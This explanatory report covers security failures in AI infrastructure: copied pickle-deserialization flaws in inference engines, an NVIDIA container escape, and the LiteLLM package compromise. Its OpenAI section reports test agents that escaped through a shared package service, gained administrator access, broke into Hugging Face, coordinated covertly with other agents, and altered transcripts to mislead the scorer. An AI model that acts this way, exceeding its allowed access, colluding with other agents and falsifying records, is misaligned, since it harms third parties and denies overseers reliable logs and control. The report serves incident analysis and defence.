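Proving that a kernel adds numbers in the right order is little help if an attacker can take over the server running it. In 2024 and 2025, Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, found that attackers could do this through several of the best-known inference engines.

### One flaw in several inference engines

An inference engine usually consists of several programs that send one another messages. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted such messages over a network connection without checking who had sent them, then decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run their own code on the server.

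Oligo found nearly identical code in other engines and called the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) covered its report that November. The developers responded in different ways:

| Software | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Switched to a safer data format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
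| Max Server | Modular | Switched to a safer data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | No fix |

The first four flaws have entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. The engines had the same flaw because their developers had copied one another's code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both projects.

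Oligo took over TensorRT-LLM and Max Server in demonstrations, but its report names no victims. Oligo also found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. That count is a poor estimate of how many were vulnerable, because many other programs use the same messaging library.

vLLM's fix is awkward for an auditor, who may still need the vulnerable engine, on an isolated machine, to replay older records. A dishonest operator could also exploit such a flaw on purpose. It could start an approved image, pass attestation, and then send the server a message that makes it run undeclared code.

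### A flaw underneath the container

Operators often package AI software in containers, which isolate it from other programs on the same machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, listed as CVE-2025-23266 in the public vulnerability database GCVE. According to NVIDIA's description, which Tenable repeats in *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, the flaw was in the steps that prepare a container to start, and an attacker could use it to run code with elevated permissions.

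TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports a flaw with a severity of 9.0 out of 10 that affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. An attacker inside one container could gain full control of the machine, which is especially dangerous in cloud services where customers share hardware. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of a related product, GPU Operator, according to AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*.

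The toolkit runs on the host machine, outside the container, so an auditor who checked only the container image's hash would have seen the approved value whether or not the operator had installed the fix. An approved image therefore has to include the host's software, or the operator has to attest to that software separately.

### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Once installed, these versions collected passwords and access keys from the computer and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads.

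The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner they had already compromised. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy while preparing releases, and their build system did not pin it to a specific version. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the scanner shared an environment with the rest of the release process, so it could read the long-lived keys for publishing packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and reached another package, telnyx, on 27 March.

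People discovered the attack partly by luck. Trend Micro says a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the computers it was trying to steal from. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that its team was the first to alert PyPI.

The two official accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The download count supports PyPI's figure. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions average about 780 a minute over 152 minutes, or 46% of the normal rate, but nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, which is far above it. Using the longer period, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version automatically.

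Installations that specified an older version were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were also safe, because LiteLLM's developers had fixed the version of every package in it. This is good evidence that an approved image can keep out compromised new releases, but fixing versions also preserves any flaws already present. An operator that had frozen its software in early 2025 would have avoided LiteLLM's malware but kept the vulnerable vLLM engine.

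PyPI recommends that installers ignore package versions less than, for example, three days old. A three-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. PyPI warns that the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to let those through. It also recommends lock files, which list each package's version and hash.

The attack on LiteLLM did not add malicious code to its source on GitHub, so a reproducible build would have revealed that the published packages did not match that source. Afterwards, the developers compared earlier releases with their source and found no differences. They also separated testing from publishing, began moving to short-lived keys and started signing their container images.

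### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In 2026, OpenAI's test environment already had one protection against such attacks, which was that its agents couldn't download software directly from public sites. They had to use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. In July, agents escaped through this service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

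The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI published a technical report in August with the following sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents in Artifactory |
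| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity makes Artifactory fail; OpenAI discovers the compromise and rebuilds the service |
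| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents get out through another flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the incident to its own agents |

At Hugging Face, the agents used passwords and keys that users had accidentally made public, together with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, which are programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access on several groups of machines.

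OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach, but it missed some warnings and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The repair in early July also shows the weakness of fixing one flaw at a time, because OpenAI blocked the functions that the agents had exploited but left the agents connected to a complicated service with other flaws.

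The package store Artifactory made the attack worse because so many agents shared it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack. A separate package store for each group of agents would have kept many of them apart, but OpenAI would have had to maintain and monitor many more systems.

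Agents also replaced Artifactory's stored copy of a trusted container image with an image of their own under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its machines ran the replacement. A machine that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the replacement, while one that requested it by name could have accepted it.

Flaws in the test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR quotes the benchmark's developers, who think that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. This estimate may be higher than 22% because a model can sometimes succeed in an unintended way. One careful review of the tasks could have removed this incentive for every laboratory that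 used the test.

### What investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the break-in, and it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. An auditor could likewise check an operator's records against those of another company, which the operator usually can't change.

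Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had written and done. From these they worked out which agent started the main message board, how the others found it and how they divided the work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

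Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had restarted, and some ended too early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. It saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July and none of the messages from before it. OpenAI told METR that the switch to a new service had erased those messages, although OpenAI's own report says it preserved the old service's storage.

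Some of the surviving records were false, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. Many agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed the test's scorer would read them. METR estimates that in more than 7% of the transcripts, the agent at least once ran a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded commands that the agents had made misleading.

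Replay would not have exposed this deception, because the model would write the same command again whatever the container had run. The auditor needs a separate log of what each container did, kept where the agent can't reach it. METR says the false entries it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it can't rule out having missed others that were harder to spot.

OpenAI and METR also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers online, and Fortune (2026) reported the same explanation in July. METR concludes they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's account is more detailed on this point, but it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These helpers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the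 researchers didn't notice for some time.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation and could remove confidential information from its report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report marks a removal. It also admits that, in some decisions about wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which could take weeks or months. Outsiders could do that only if the developer had kept detailed training records and was willing to share them.

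### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, which isolate programs from the host more strongly than ordinary containers do. Two independent sets of network controls surround these machines, so that one mistake should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to search for new weaknesses, because months of changes may make a secure system insecure.

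Monitoring now covers the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding dangerous behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what the monitor should look for. In May and June, people had noticed suspicious activity and let the agents continue, so the new rule for pausing may matter more than the extra alerts.

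### Would one shared stack be safer?

These cases can't show whether operators using standard stacks suffer fewer break-ins, because nobody has compared similar operators with and without them. The reports also omit undiscovered flaws and any incidents that companies chose not to disclose. Some reports come from firms that sell protection against the attacks they describe. The LiteLLM case comes closest to a comparison, but users who had pinned an older version escaped only because they never downloaded the malware.

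The cases are more useful for understanding how particular arrangements fail:

| Case | How a shared, reviewed stack might have helped | How sharing increased the damage |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowMQ | One review and one fix could have covered every engine | Copied code spread the flaw |
| NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | One update fixed it | Operators on every affected version were exposed at once |
| LiteLLM | An image with fixed versions kept the malware out | One compromised scanner led to many victims |
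| OpenAI's Artifactory | A reviewed design could have separated the agents | One service connected agents that should have been isolated |

ShadowMQ combined the disadvantages of uniform and diverse software, because the engines shared a flaw but each team had to fix it separately. vLLM's fix came seven months after Meta's, and SGLang still had only a partial one. A common messaging library with its own maintainers would have been safer than copied code, provided every engine installed the updates.

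A different approach is to have two independent teams write separate software to the same numerical specification, which requires identical outputs. Any difference between their results would reveal a fault or an attack in at least one version. Without the specification, rounding differences would hide those caused by faults or attacks. To falsify an answer unnoticed, an attacker would have to compromise both versions and make them give the same false result.

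Having two versions of the software protects against serious flaws only if the versions are independent. If each has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both versions have one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Suppose instead that the versions share a library with a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and the rest of each version has about a 3% chance. Each version still has a risk of about 5%, but the chance that both are flawed rises to about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Two engines that copy each other's code therefore provide much less protection than two independent ones.

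Writing and maintaining at least two engines takes a lot of work, and operators can't use a new type of model until every engine supports it. A fixed order of addition can also be slow, as with Gensyn's RepOps. The operator could avoid much of this work and delay by using one fast engine for all its customers while the auditor runs an independent version on a small sample. Cankaya's emulator is an early example of such a version. A mistake in the specification would still affect both versions.

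Checking that outputs match would also have missed the main harm in the LiteLLM attack. Malware can steal passwords without changing a model's answer, so operators would still need to control which packages they install and monitor what their servers send out.
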